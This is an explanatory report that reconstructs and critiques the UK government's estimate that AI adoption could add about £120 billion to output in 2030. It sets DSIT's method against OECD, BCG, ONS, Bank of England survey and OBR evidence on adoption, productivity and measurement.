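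The 2026 paper also cites Danish administrative data in which chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. This is limited evidence against a productivity gain, because workers who finish faster may produce more for the same pay, in which case the employer benefits and neither earnings nor hours change. The data do show that saving time on individual tasks does not necessarily raise workers' pay.

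### Replies and later estimates

In their reply to Acemoglu, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the task-based framework but changed the assumptions. They estimated that AI would add about 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure and close to the OECD's medium scenario for the UK. The same formula can therefore produce a negligible effect or one comparable to the computer boom, depending on the inputs.

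Another reply is that AI has improved since the experiments Acemoglu relied on. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) followed the translation study with experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It extrapolated from the gains that newer models brought and estimated an average gain per task of 175% over the decade. Multiplying this by Acemoglu's 19.9% exposure and 0.57 labour share gives productivity growth of 20% over ten years, 28 times his result.

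Better models are a good reason to raise Acemoglu's estimate, but they explain only part of the increase to 20%. The calculation leaves out his estimate that AI would be profitable for only 23% of exposed tasks, which would reduce the result to 4.6%. It also uses a gain in output per hour where Acemoglu used a saving in costs. A 175% gain in output per hour reduces the time a task takes by only 64%. With both changes, the result is about 1.7%, still more than twice Acemoglu's. These totals are all rough, because Hulten's theorem applies to small changes and a gain of 175% is large.

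The OECD economists have raised their highest estimate of how much AI could add to annual total factor productivity growth in the United States. Their 2024 study put it at 0.6 percentage points. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a review from spring 2025, gave a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and has a maximum of 0.9 points. These figures are not directly comparable with the UK's 1.27 because they measure total factor productivity. Multiplying the latest maximum by 1.5 gives 1.35, slightly above the UK's rapid scenario.

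Other recent estimates for the UK are lower than the OECD's. Bellon and colleagues cite a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points of total factor productivity growth a year from the IMF working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (2025). That is roughly 0.15 to 0.75 points of labour productivity growth. BCG's range for labour productivity is 0.3 to 0.8 points. The top of each range is below the 0.97 points used for the £120 billion estimate.

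BCG's growth rates are lower than the OECD's even though it assumes faster adoption. In BCG's model, the share of firms using AI rises by 68 percentage points in ten years, compared with 55 in the OECD's rapid scenario. The growth rates are lower because BCG assumed smaller gains per task in much of the economy, used different exposure ratings and considered only what AI can do now. BCG was less cautious when a source gave a range of productivity gains, and used the upper limit.

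### What the formula leaves out

Like Public First's method, the formula covers only the work people do today, so it leaves out new products, which may be one of the main ways firms benefit from AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* describes research from 2024 in which firms that invested more in AI skills grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so it can't be treated as an equal gain in national output.

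Faster research is potentially a much larger omission. In the OECD method, AI raises productivity once, as firms adopt it, and the extra growth ends when adoption levels off. If AI helped scientists and engineers produce new ideas more quickly, growth could stay higher for much longer. Filippucci and colleagues write in their slides that long-run productivity growth depends critically on whether AI boosts innovation. Bellon and colleagues think that current estimates could prove conservative for this reason.

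Economists disagree about how large AI's effect on research could be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes Benjamin Jones's argument that the steps AI cannot easily improve will hold back the rest. If a laboratory must wait a year for trial results, having ideas ten times as fast does not help much. The paper also cites a 2026 model in which growth accelerates without limit despite such bottlenecks, if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

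Adjustment costs work in the other direction. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and connect AI to their existing systems, and they pay for this before they see the benefit. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. BCG says its model leaves out these adjustment costs, as do the OECD's and Acemoglu's. It says the same of the movement of workers and capital between sectors, but the OECD economists did model that in their US study.

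Adjustment costs matter more than new discoveries for the government's 2030 estimate, because firms would bear many of those costs before then, while discoveries usually take years to become products that raise output. Together, the two omissions make a figure for 2030 more likely to be too high than too low, unless AI speeds up research and its use in industry much sooner than earlier technologies did.

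Like Public First's, the OECD result depends on people using the time they save productively. BCG states this assumption for its own model, in which workers spend the time on other useful tasks in the same job. If employers cut jobs instead, output per worker can rise much faster than total output. For example, if productivity rises by 10% but 5% of workers lose their jobs and don't find others, output grows by only 4.5%. The OECD growth rates would include the full 10%, because they measure labour productivity, not employment.

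The OECD method also leaves out the direct effect of spending on AI, since it includes investment only as a response to higher productivity. A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not any firm later becomes more productive by using it, although imported chips and equipment do not count towards UK output. A construction boom could therefore raise output before firms change how they work, and a collapse in that spending could lower output even as adoption rose.

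## How DSIT turned growth rates into £120 billion

The growth rates that DSIT took from Filippucci and colleagues are averages for 2024 to 2034. The government wanted an amount in pounds for 2030, so DSIT had to decide how much of the ten-year gain would have arrived by then. It assumed that the gain would grow in step with AI adoption and that most firms would adopt late. Under these assumptions, about 41% of the gain arrives by 2030 in the medium scenario.

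### The five equations

DSIT's worked example in the January explainer from the UK government covers the medium scenario. It begins with the share of firms that will use AI in 2030:

*adoption in 2030 = 5% × (47% ÷ 5%)^(6/10) = 19.2%*

Adoption rises from 5% to 47% over ten years, which is a 9.4-fold increase. DSIT assumed that it would grow by the same proportion every year, about 25%. The exponent is 6/10 because 2030 is six years into the ten-year period. Out of 1,000 firms, 50 would use AI in 2024, 63 in 2025, 192 in 2030 and 470 in 2034. The number of firms adopting AI each year would rise from 13 in the first year to 94 in the last.

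The second equation expresses adoption in 2030 as a share of adoption in 2034:

*adoption adjustment = 19.2% ÷ 47% = 40.8%*

DSIT assumed that the economy would have this percentage of the ten-year productivity gain by 2030. That is reasonable if all firms gain about the same amount from AI and do so as soon as they adopt it.

The third equation turns the annual growth rate into a ten-year gain:

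*ten-year gain = (1 + 0.97%)^10 − 1 = 10.1%*

Ten years at 0.97% would add up to 9.7% without compounding. DSIT's compounded figure of 10.1% is very slightly too high, because the OECD rate is an addition to growth that would happen anyway. If growth rises from 1.7% a year to 2.67%, output after ten years is 10.0% higher than it would have been. Correcting this would take about £2 billion off the final result.

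The last two equations combine these numbers and convert them into pounds:

*gain by 2030 = 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%*

*extra output in 2030 = 4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion*

DSIT calculated with more decimal places than it published, since exactly 4.1% of £2,840 billion would be £116 billion. The final step applies a gain in output per worker to the whole economy's output, which is correct only if AI does not change how many people work.

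### The slow and rapid scenarios

DSIT published the inputs for the other two scenarios but no worked examples. Putting those inputs through the same equations gives the results below.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Growth in adoption each year | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
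| Adoption in 2030 as a share of 2034 | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Extra growth a year, ten-year average | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain by 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra output in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

The slow and rapid results match the published range of £55–140 billion, so the explainer contains everything needed to reproduce it.

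More firms use AI in 2030 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but a smaller share of the final gain is in place by then, 37% compared with 49%. Adoption grows at a constant rate in each scenario, so the share in place by 2030 depends only on how much adoption grows in the remaining four years. In the slow scenario, adoption grows 20% a year and roughly doubles between 2030 and 2034, so in 2030 it is about half of its final level. In the rapid scenario, it grows 28% a year and multiplies by 2.7, so in 2030 it is little more than a third of its final level.

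This makes the range for 2030 narrower than the range for the decade. The rapid scenario's productivity gain is 3.4 times the slow scenario's by 2034, but only 2.6 times in 2030.

### What "central" means

If Narayan's £120 billion is DSIT's £117 billion rounded to the nearest £10 billion, the same rounding would raise the bottom of the range from £55 billion to £60 billion.

In the reply published by UK Parliament, "central" refers to the middle of DSIT's three adoption paths. In ordinary use, a central estimate is often the most likely value, or one that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Stan's article came close to that reading when it said the government "now expects" £120 billion. DSIT gave the scenarios no probabilities, so its calculation can't support either meaning.

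The medium result is £62 billion above the slow one and £24 billion below the rapid one. If the three scenarios were equally likely, their average would be about £105 billion. For the average to equal the medium result of £117 billion, the rapid scenario would have to be about 2.6 times as likely as the slow one. There may be good reasons to believe that, but DSIT did not give any.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the G7 study to more countries and also uses medium-paced adoption as its central scenario. The OECD economists think falling costs and ease of use point to faster adoption, but they also expect firms to need major investment in data, skills and reorganisation before AI becomes part of their core business. They chose the medium path as a balance between these two considerations.

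A UK government press release about free AI courses quotes only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". "Up to" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that the figure depends on the fastest of the three adoption paths.

### How much depends on timing

DSIT published only one way of spreading the gain over the decade. The other amounts in the table below come from changing one assumption at a time in DSIT's equations, and are not government estimates.

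| Assumption | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |
| Productivity grows at the ten-year average rate every year | £67 billion | £169 billion | £223 billion |
| Adoption rises by the same number of points every year | £75 billion | £185 billion | £242 billion |
| Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 80% | £60 billion | £145 billion | £201 billion |
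| Firms gain from AI one year after adopting it | £46 billion | £94 billion | £110 billion |

The simplest way to turn the OECD's growth rate into a figure for 2030 is to compound 0.97% for six years, which gives a gain of 6.0%, or £169 billion. Readers who know only Narayan's reply might well try this, because the reply presents the growth rates and the amounts in pounds as equivalent.

DSIT's result is lower because the extra growth from AI starts well below its ten-year average and ends well above it. On the medium path, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.8 points in 2030 and 1.9 points in 2034. The average over the six years to 2030 is about 0.5 points. The £117 billion therefore requires much less extra growth before 2030 than the headline rate suggests, but the full ten-year gain depends on very fast growth in the four years after 2030.

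If adoption rose in a straight line, by 4.2 percentage points a year, 30.2% of firms would use AI in 2030 and the gain would be even higher, at £185 billion. New technologies rarely spread so evenly, so this figure is more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on the shape of the adoption curve than as a realistic alternative.

An S-shaped curve is a more serious alternative, because Filippucci and colleagues used one to project adoption in the first place. DSIT took the start and end points of their projection and joined them with a different curve. The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

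*adoption = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × years since the midpoint))*

The ceiling is the highest rate adoption can reach, the midpoint is when adoption is halfway to that ceiling, and e is a constant, about 2.718. DSIT's curve has no ceiling, so if adoption kept growing by 25% a year after 2034, more than 100% of firms would be using AI by 2038. This doesn't directly affect the estimate, because DSIT stopped at 2034, but the curve is too low in the years before then.

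In their 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues set the ceiling at 80% of firms. With that ceiling, an S-shaped curve from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034 rises by a third in the first year and by 15% in the last, while DSIT's rises by 25% every year. The two curves start and end at the same points, but the S-shaped one is higher in between. It reaches 23.6% in 2030 instead of 19.2%, which raises the gain from £117 billion to £145 billion. A higher ceiling would bring the gain closer to DSIT's figure, to £136 billion if the ceiling were 100%.

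The S-shaped curve also removes the odd difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. With it, all three scenarios reach between 50% and 53% of their final gain by 2030. The rapid result rises by £60 billion and the slow one by only £5 billion, so DSIT's choice of curve matters most for the top of the range.

DSIT was still right to put most of the gain late in the decade. BCG also uses a logistic curve in its UK model, with a speed and ceiling taken from British internet use. It finds that adoption grows fastest around 2031 and 2032, and warns that counting the full gain in every year would roughly double its ten-year total.

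There is also a case for a lower figure. In DSIT's equations, each firm gets its whole productivity gain in the year it adopts AI, which leaves out the slow start that the J-curve describes. In DSIT's medium scenario, a one-year delay would cut the 2030 gain by a fifth, to £94 billion, and a two-year delay would cut it to £75 billion.

The central result is sensitive to the starting adoption rate of 5%, which the OECD economists had to estimate. With everything else unchanged, starting from 4% would lower the result to £107 billion, and starting from 6% would raise it to £126 billion. When the starting rate is higher, adoption has less far to go, so more of the gain arrives early.

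Errors in the 2034 adoption rate, which DSIT read off a chart, matter less. A true rate of 45% instead of 47% would give £120 billion, and 50% would give £115 billion. The higher rate gives the lower result because the ten-year gain is a separate input, so raising 2034 adoption leaves that gain unchanged but moves more of it beyond 2030.

### The gain that 2024 output already includes

For 2024, DSIT's second equation gives an adoption adjustment of 5% ÷ 47%, or 10.6%. This implies that the economy already had about a tenth of its ten-year gain before the decade began, an effect the worked example does not show. That tenth equals 1.1% of output, or about £28 billion in 2024.

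AI may have made some firms more productive by 2024. If so, their extra output is already part of the £2,568 billion that the UK produced that year, which DSIT used to build its baseline. Adding the whole 4.1% to that baseline would count the early gain twice.

The amount to subtract depends on what the OECD growth rates measure. In the 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues write that their earlier studies counted all the gains from the expected level of adoption, including any that firms had already made. In that case, the 10.1% is the gain from 47% of firms using AI, and the part due to the first 5% has to be subtracted. That part is worth just over £30 billion on the 2030 baseline, which leaves about £87 billion.

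The growth rates themselves fit a different reading slightly better. Both the growth rate and the rise in adoption are 31% higher in the rapid scenario than in the medium one, while the level of adoption in 2034 is only 28% higher. This suggests that the 10.1% might be the gain from the increase in adoption alone, although an error of one percentage point in reading the chart could account for the difference. If so, none of the 10.1% had arrived in 2024, and the share in place by 2030 would be:

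*(19.2% − 5%) ÷ (47% − 5%) = 34%*

That is how BCG scales the gains in its own model. It would make DSIT's central result about £97 billion.

Either correction would take the central estimate below £100 billion if DSIT kept its adoption curve. But with an S-shaped curve as well as the 2024 gain removed, the medium scenario comes to £114 billion or £127 billion, depending on how one reads the OECD rates. DSIT's £117 billion lies between the two, so the effects of its adoption curve and its double counting roughly cancel out.

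The same two changes do not cancel out at the ends of the range. They lower the slow result from £55 billion to between £41 billion and £49 billion, and raise the rapid one from £141 billion to between £170 billion and £185 billion. The central figure is therefore more robust than the range, which is too narrow even if all the OECD's assumptions are correct.

### The baseline matters less

DSIT took its growth forecasts from a spreadsheet that accompanied the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (March 2025). Milliken, Bruce and Abdulla reported for Reuters in November 2025 that the OBR had since cut its growth forecast for 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4%, and its forecasts for 2027 to 2029 from between 1.7% and 1.8% to 1.5%. It raised only its forecast for 2025, from 1.0% to 1.5%.

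The spring 2026 forecast, in the OBR's *Where can I find your latest forecasts*, implies growth of about 9.0% between 2024 and 2030, compared with 10.6% in DSIT's calculation. Using it would lower the 2030 baseline from £2,840 billion to £2,800 billion. The AI gain is 4.1% of the baseline, so it would fall by less than £2 billion, to £116 billion, which is a smaller change than rounding £117 billion up to £120 billion.

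Even if the economy did not grow between 2024 and 2030, the formula would give £106 billion. Using the OBR's October 2026 forecast, in which higher energy prices reduce growth next year, would therefore barely change the result.

Inflation makes more difference than growth. DSIT does not specify in its explainer which year's prices it uses, but it starts from the value of output in 2024 and applies growth rates that exclude inflation, so the £117 billion is in 2024 prices. The OBR's spring 2026 forecast for growth including inflation would put the baseline at about £3,200 billion in 2030, and 4.1% of that is about £132 billion. This larger amount is the appropriate one to compare with estimates in 2030 prices.

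A harder problem is that the baseline may already include some gains from AI. DSIT called the difference between its two paths "the productivity benefits of AI adoption", which treats the OBR forecast as a path without further gains from AI. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci and colleagues caution that their estimates "should not be simply added to existing growth projections", because such projections usually assume some continued technological progress. If the OBR's forecast for 2030 already contained AI gains worth 1% of output, or £28 billion, AI could still be responsible for £117 billion of output that year, but the economy would be only £89 billion larger than the forecast.

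## Whether adoption, AI capability and productivity match the assumptions

According to an official business survey cited in the OBR's October forecast, 30% of UK businesses used at least one type of AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. DSIT's medium scenario starts from 5% in 2024 and reaches 19.2% in 2030. The survey and the scenario measure different things, so the 30% figure does not necessarily mean that firms passed the scenario's 2030 level four years early.

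### What the 5% counts

The 5% from Filippucci and colleagues covers only firms that use AI regularly in their core functions. The official Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey is much broader. According to *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (July 2026), the ONS gives firms a list of technologies, such as text generation, visual content creation and robotics, and counts any firm that uses at least one, whether lightly or throughout production.

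With the survey's figure of 30% adoption in 2026, DSIT's formula implies that the economy already has 64% of its ten-year gain, or about £170 billion of extra output this year. UK productivity has not risen by anything like that much, so the survey figure fits the formula poorly.

The right comparison is with DSIT's own figures for 2026, in which 7.8% of firms use AI in their core functions under the medium scenario, 7.2% under the slow one and 8.2% under the rapid one. The scenarios are still so close that it would be hard to tell which one the UK is following, even with a perfect survey.

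The trend in the ONS survey is more informative than the level. The share of firms using any AI was about 10% in September 2023. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) reports 23% for September 2025, and the 2026 release reports 25% for that December. The share doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, which is growth of about 41% a year, compared with 25% in DSIT's medium scenario. If core use had grown as fast as use of any kind, it would have risen from 5% to 10% and would now be ahead of all three paths. That depends on whether recent adopters use AI as seriously as earlier ones did, and there is little evidence on this.

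### How deeply firms use AI

Other surveys produce very different adoption rates, depending on who answers and what counts as use. The highest UK figure, 71% of firms using some AI, comes from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined the panel with similar surveys in the United States, Germany and Australia. A British Chambers of Commerce survey put UK adoption at 54%, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). In a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses, reported in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*, the share using AI fell sharply when the question was about use in daily work across the whole business.

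| Source | Date | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI technology, according to a senior executive | 71% of firms |
| IT Brief UK | March 2026 | Actively using AI; 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized firms | 54% of firms |
| ONS | June 2026 | Any AI technology, firms with 10 or more employees | 35% of firms |
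| OBR, citing the ONS | September 2026 | Any AI technology, firms of all sizes | 30% of firms |
| SME Web | 2026 | Regular use, micro and small firms | 21% of firms |
| SME Web | 2026 | AI embedded in daily work across the business, micro and small firms | 6% of firms |
| DSIT, medium scenario | 2026 | Regular use in core functions | 7.8% of firms |

In June 2026 the ONS asked firms for the first time how extensively they use AI. Of the firms with 10 or more employees that use AI, 10% said they use it extensively, and 15% said more than half of their employees use it in their daily work. Since 35% of firms this size use AI, about 3.5% of all firms this size use it extensively, and about 5% have most of their staff using it. On a looser measure, roughly 21% of all firms this size use AI to improve their business operations, which is close to 60% of those that use it.

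DSIT's 7.8% lies between these figures, nearer to the stricter ones. None of the questions matches the OECD economists' definition, and the ONS describes the answers on extent of use as early indications, partly because many large firms did not know. Still, there is no good evidence in the survey that core use is far ahead of DSIT's path, and on the strictest measure it is behind that path.

The share of firms with 10 or more employees that use AI has almost tripled since September 2023, but the average number of AI technologies per adopter has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. This average is an imperfect guide to how deeply firms use AI, because a firm could rebuild its whole business around one tool. The most common technology is text generation with language models, which 18% of firms use.

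According to the ONS, 49% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. But among firms that use AI, 17% of the small ones call their use extensive, compared with 9% of the large ones. In a firm with five employees, a few enthusiasts can change how the whole firm works.

DSIT's formula treats the share of firms that adopt AI as if it were their share of output. Like a simple count of firms, it therefore gives a two-person shop as much weight as a supermarket chain. This understates AI's reach across the economy if large firms adopt first, and overstates it if the most intensive users are mostly very small firms.

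Adoption also varies widely by sector, from 58% of firms in information and communication to 13% in construction. This is broadly the pattern the OECD economists expected from their exposure ratings. However, the ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, agriculture, energy supply, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. Finance is one of the most exposed sectors, and Yotzov and colleagues find that it has one of the highest adoption rates in the UK. The survey is also voluntary, and only 26.7% of the firms the ONS approached in June responded.

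Future growth in adoption will probably have to come more from firms using AI more heavily than from more firms starting to use it. Across the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied, 69% of firms already use some AI and 75% expect to be using it within three years. The executives who answered the UK survey use AI themselves for an average of only 1.4 hours a week, up from 0.9 hours in early 2025.

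The expected gain depends heavily on how deeply firms adopt AI. In BCG's UK model (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026, *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right*), labour productivity growth rises by 0.3 percentage points a year if firms throughout the economy use off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots. It rises by 0.7 points if firms in six of the most exposed sectors also redesign their work around specialised tools. BCG sells advice on this kind of redesign, so it has an interest in the larger number. But if the model is roughly right, a UK in which nearly every firm had a chatbot and few changed how they worked would fall well short of DSIT's medium scenario.

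### What better AI could add

By late 2026, the most clearly outdated assumption in the UK government explainer is that AI models will be no better than those of 2023. Those models mostly answered one request at a time. Developers have since built agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Ruparel and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that firms had yet to see the full benefit of rapid advances since the start of the year, particularly in coding. They also warned that newer tools may already be better than some of those their estimates were based on. According to the survey data they cite, only 7% of UK firms using AI use agents.

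Their article gives an example of how far results can exceed the 30% gain per task in the OECD study. The consumer goods company Reckitt introduced custom AI tools for marketing tasks that took up 30–50% of employees' time, and the time they spent on routine work fell by up to 90%. For an employee who spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks, a 30% productivity gain would save 3.7 hours, while a 90% cut in time would save 14.4. The 90% figure is the best result from one company, reported by consultants who sell such projects, so it is not evidence of typical gains.

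Better models could raise the government's estimate in three ways. First, they could save more time on tasks AI already helps with. If the gain per task were 45% instead of 30%, DSIT's central result for 2030 would rise from £117 billion to about £180 billion. Second, they could do tasks that 2023 models could not. If national exposure were 60% instead of about 50%, the result would be about £142 billion. Third, they could make adoption easier, since firms need less expertise to use an agent that can connect itself to their files and systems.

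The first two improvements add little to output until firms make serious use of the models. If the gain per task doubled to 60% but adoption was slower than assumed, with only 10% of firms using AI in their core functions by 2030, DSIT's formula would give about £128 billion, not much more than the original £120 billion.

There are good reasons to expect a delay. Ruparel and colleagues write that, in BCG's experience, about 10% of the effort in a successful AI project goes into the algorithms, 20% into technology and data, and 70% into people and processes. A new model helps mainly with the algorithms. The ONS found that only 11% of firms with 10 or more employees had given AI training to more than half their workforce. In the survey that IT Brief UK describes, 86% of the small and medium-sized firms that used AI said job roles had not changed.

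Once a company has connected AI to its records and trained its staff, it can often switch to a better model quickly and cheaply. Progress since 2023 may therefore bring large gains at a few firms long before it affects the national total. Better models could still have a substantial effect by 2030, but this will depend on how many firms have reorganised their work.

### Productivity by sector

If AI were already making the economy more productive, the gains should be largest in the sectors that produce AI or use it most. The OBR looked for this pattern in output per worker. The table shows average annual growth in selected sectors, and its last column compares the latest period with the years before the pandemic.

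| Sector | 2016–19 | Early 2022 to late 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | Change since 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% | +2.6 points |
| Accommodation and food | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% | +2.1 points |
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% | +2.0 points |
| Construction | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% | +1.7 points |
| Manufacturing | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% | +1.4 points |
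| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | −2.0% | 2.4% | +1.2 points |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% | −2.2 points |
| Administrative and support | 1.2% | 2.7% | −1.3% | −2.5 points |

Productivity growth does not consistently follow AI use across sectors. It is 7.6% a year in information and communication and 3.7% in professional services, which fits an optimistic view of AI. But growth has picked up by about as much in hotels and restaurants as in information and communication. Growth has also risen in construction, where few firms use AI. In finance, which is highly exposed to AI and where adoption is high, growth is slower than before the pandemic.

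Something other than AI must explain at least part of this. Higher labour costs are one possibility, because employers' national insurance contributions and the minimum wage have both gone up, and hotels, restaurants and shops employ many low-paid workers. If these businesses respond by cutting the jobs that add least to output, output per worker rises even if nobody works any faster. The OBR also warns that sector figures can swing sharply over short periods, and the latest figures cover only a year and a half.

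Firms' own use of AI may explain little of the growth even in information and communication. Productivity in the sector was already growing by 5.6% a year before the pandemic. Executives in the sector told the Decision Maker Panel that AI had raised productivity at their firms by an average of 0.8% over three years, whereas output per worker in the sector grew by 7.6% a year.

Across the economy as a whole, Ruparel and colleagues also find no clear link yet between UK productivity growth and either exposure to AI or its adoption. AI may still have had a small effect, which would be invisible among changes of two percentage points or more in either direction.

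### What the revised hours data change

A recent revision to the UK's official productivity figures is larger than the effect AI is expected to have had so far. In September 2026 the ONS published new estimates of how many hours people work, which raised measured growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1.0%.

The ONS previously relied on what people said about their hours in the Labour Force Survey, a household survey. For several years, those answers implied that full-time employees took less annual leave than the legal minimum. The new method draws on more sources and assumes that workers take all the leave they are entitled to. The OBR calls this a strong assumption, and the ONS is still investigating it. Assuming more leave lowers the estimate of hours worked, which raises the estimate of output per hour.

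This revision barely changed GDP, and it raised estimated growth in output per worker only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. It therefore hardly affects DSIT's formula, which uses output per worker.

The revision does, however, make AI's contribution harder to detect. In DSIT's medium scenario, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026. The revision changed average growth over 14 years by 0.6 points, about twice as much. The new estimates were due to become the official measure in November 2026. Anyone who compares a recent figure based on the new method with an older figure based on the previous one could mistake the change of method for an effect of AI.

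### What executives report

The Decision Maker Panel is the best UK source on whether executives think AI has changed output at their own firms. It receives about 2,500 responses a month. The Bank of England does not pay participants, and researchers recruit them by phone to confirm who they are. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panel's figures for output and employment have tracked the national totals for a decade.

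In the UK, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as the volume of sales per employee, over the past three years. The average effect in the UK, the United States and Germany was between 0.24% and 0.29%. DSIT's formula puts the total gain from AI in 2025 at about 1.3% of output, or £35 billion. If the executives are right, the true gain was probably less than a quarter of that, although their answers exclude any earlier gains.

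UK executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.9% over the next three years. DSIT's scenarios imply smaller gains from 2025 to 2028, of 0.6% in the slow scenario, 1.3% in the medium one and 1.6% in the rapid one. On this evidence, the government's estimate looks cautious.

But the same executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.4%. If each worker produces 1.9% more and there are 1.4% fewer workers, output rises by only about 0.5%, slightly less than in DSIT's slow scenario. DSIT did not allow for such a fall in its £117 billion estimate.

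If the executives are right about their own firms, the effect on national output should be between 0.5% and 1.9%. People who lose their jobs may find work elsewhere, including at companies that do not exist yet, which the survey can't cover. About two thirds of the expected job reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than more people leaving. The effect on the economy therefore depends heavily on whether the new workers these firms would have hired find equally productive jobs elsewhere.

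Between early 2025 and the turn of the year, UK executives came to expect AI to save more labour, but not to help them sell more. The expected productivity gain rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, while the expected fall in employment grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. The implied gain in output therefore fell from about 0.7% to 0.5%.

These averages are approximate because executives chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a "large" effect, meaning anything above 5%, as 7.5%. Across the four countries, 12% of firms expected a large gain, so counting those gains as 10% instead would add 0.3 percentage points to the average. Executives have a good record of forecasting sales and employment a year ahead, but no comparable record of forecasting the effects of a new technology over three years.

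Workers report much larger savings. Ruparel and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of frontline workers in the UK said they used AI and 36% said they saved more than eight hours a week. Eight hours is a fifth of a full-time week, so savings on that scale should be obvious to an employer. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on work that does not increase sales. They may also produce better work in the same time, which would not raise sales per employee unless customers bought or paid more.

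Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't cannot settle whether AI raises productivity. In the Decision Maker Panel, more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and so are firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. An OECD working paper, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, finds that firms that adopt AI tend to be more productive partly because they already have more skilled staff and better technology. A well-run company may adopt AI early and grow quickly without one causing the other. A better test would follow similar firms over time and check whether productivity improves after they start using AI intensively.

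### The planned AI account

The national accounts, from which the ONS calculates GDP, have no separate entry for AI. The UK follows international rules from 2008 that cover software and research but do not mention AI. A 2025 update to the rules mentions AI, and the ONS is now planning a thematic account, which brings together all the figures in the national accounts on one subject.

The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (September 2026) describes how statisticians intend to estimate AI's contribution to the economy. They have identified categories of products relevant to AI and plan to base the estimate on these, following the usual national accounts principles. The ONS has also published *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) in the same series on the digital economy.

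AI's contribution to economic output is difficult to measure. Many firms, particularly in retail, hospitality and manufacturing, use free AI tools, which have no price for statisticians to record. Other firms build their own tools, so there is no sale to record. If a British insurer pays an American company for a model that runs in an Irish data centre, it is also unclear which country's output should include each part of the service.

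Estimates of investment can change a great deal when methods improve. Recently revised ONS estimates show that business investment in digital infrastructure rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024, according to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*. The total includes data centres, cables and the software that runs IT systems, so only part of it relates to AI.

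An account organised by product would show how much the UK spends on AI and how much AI it produces. It would probably not show how much more an accountant or an engineer produces with AI's help, which is the effect DSIT tried to estimate. The University of Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz argue that economic statistics need to be more detailed and focus on tasks and outcomes. For a hospital, that could mean recording how quickly doctors get accurate scan results, as well as its spending on software.

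The ONS aims to decide by March 2027 which aspects of AI to measure first, and to advise whether the account is feasible and worthwhile. It is also considering how to measure firms' use of agents. Its new dataset linking employers with their employees, combined with the new survey questions on extensive use, could show whether firms that use AI extensively later produce more per worker, and what happens to their former employees.

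## The Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast and the public finances

On 28 October 2026, two days after Narayan's reply, the OBR published a forecast with a much smaller official estimate of AI's effect on the economy. It assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points towards the end of the five-year forecast period. That is equivalent to about £20 billion of extra output in 2030, a sixth of DSIT's central estimate of £120 billion. The Treasury uses the OBR's forecast, not DSIT's estimate, to plan taxes and public spending.

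### The OBR's role

Parliament established the OBR by law in 2011. Its core duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances, according to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury. At each Budget, the OBR forecasts the economy, tax revenue and public spending, and judges whether the government has a better-than-even chance of meeting its own fiscal rules.

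That test requires a median forecast, meaning the outcome is as likely to be above it as below it. "Central" therefore has a more precise meaning in the OBR's documents than in Narayan's reply.

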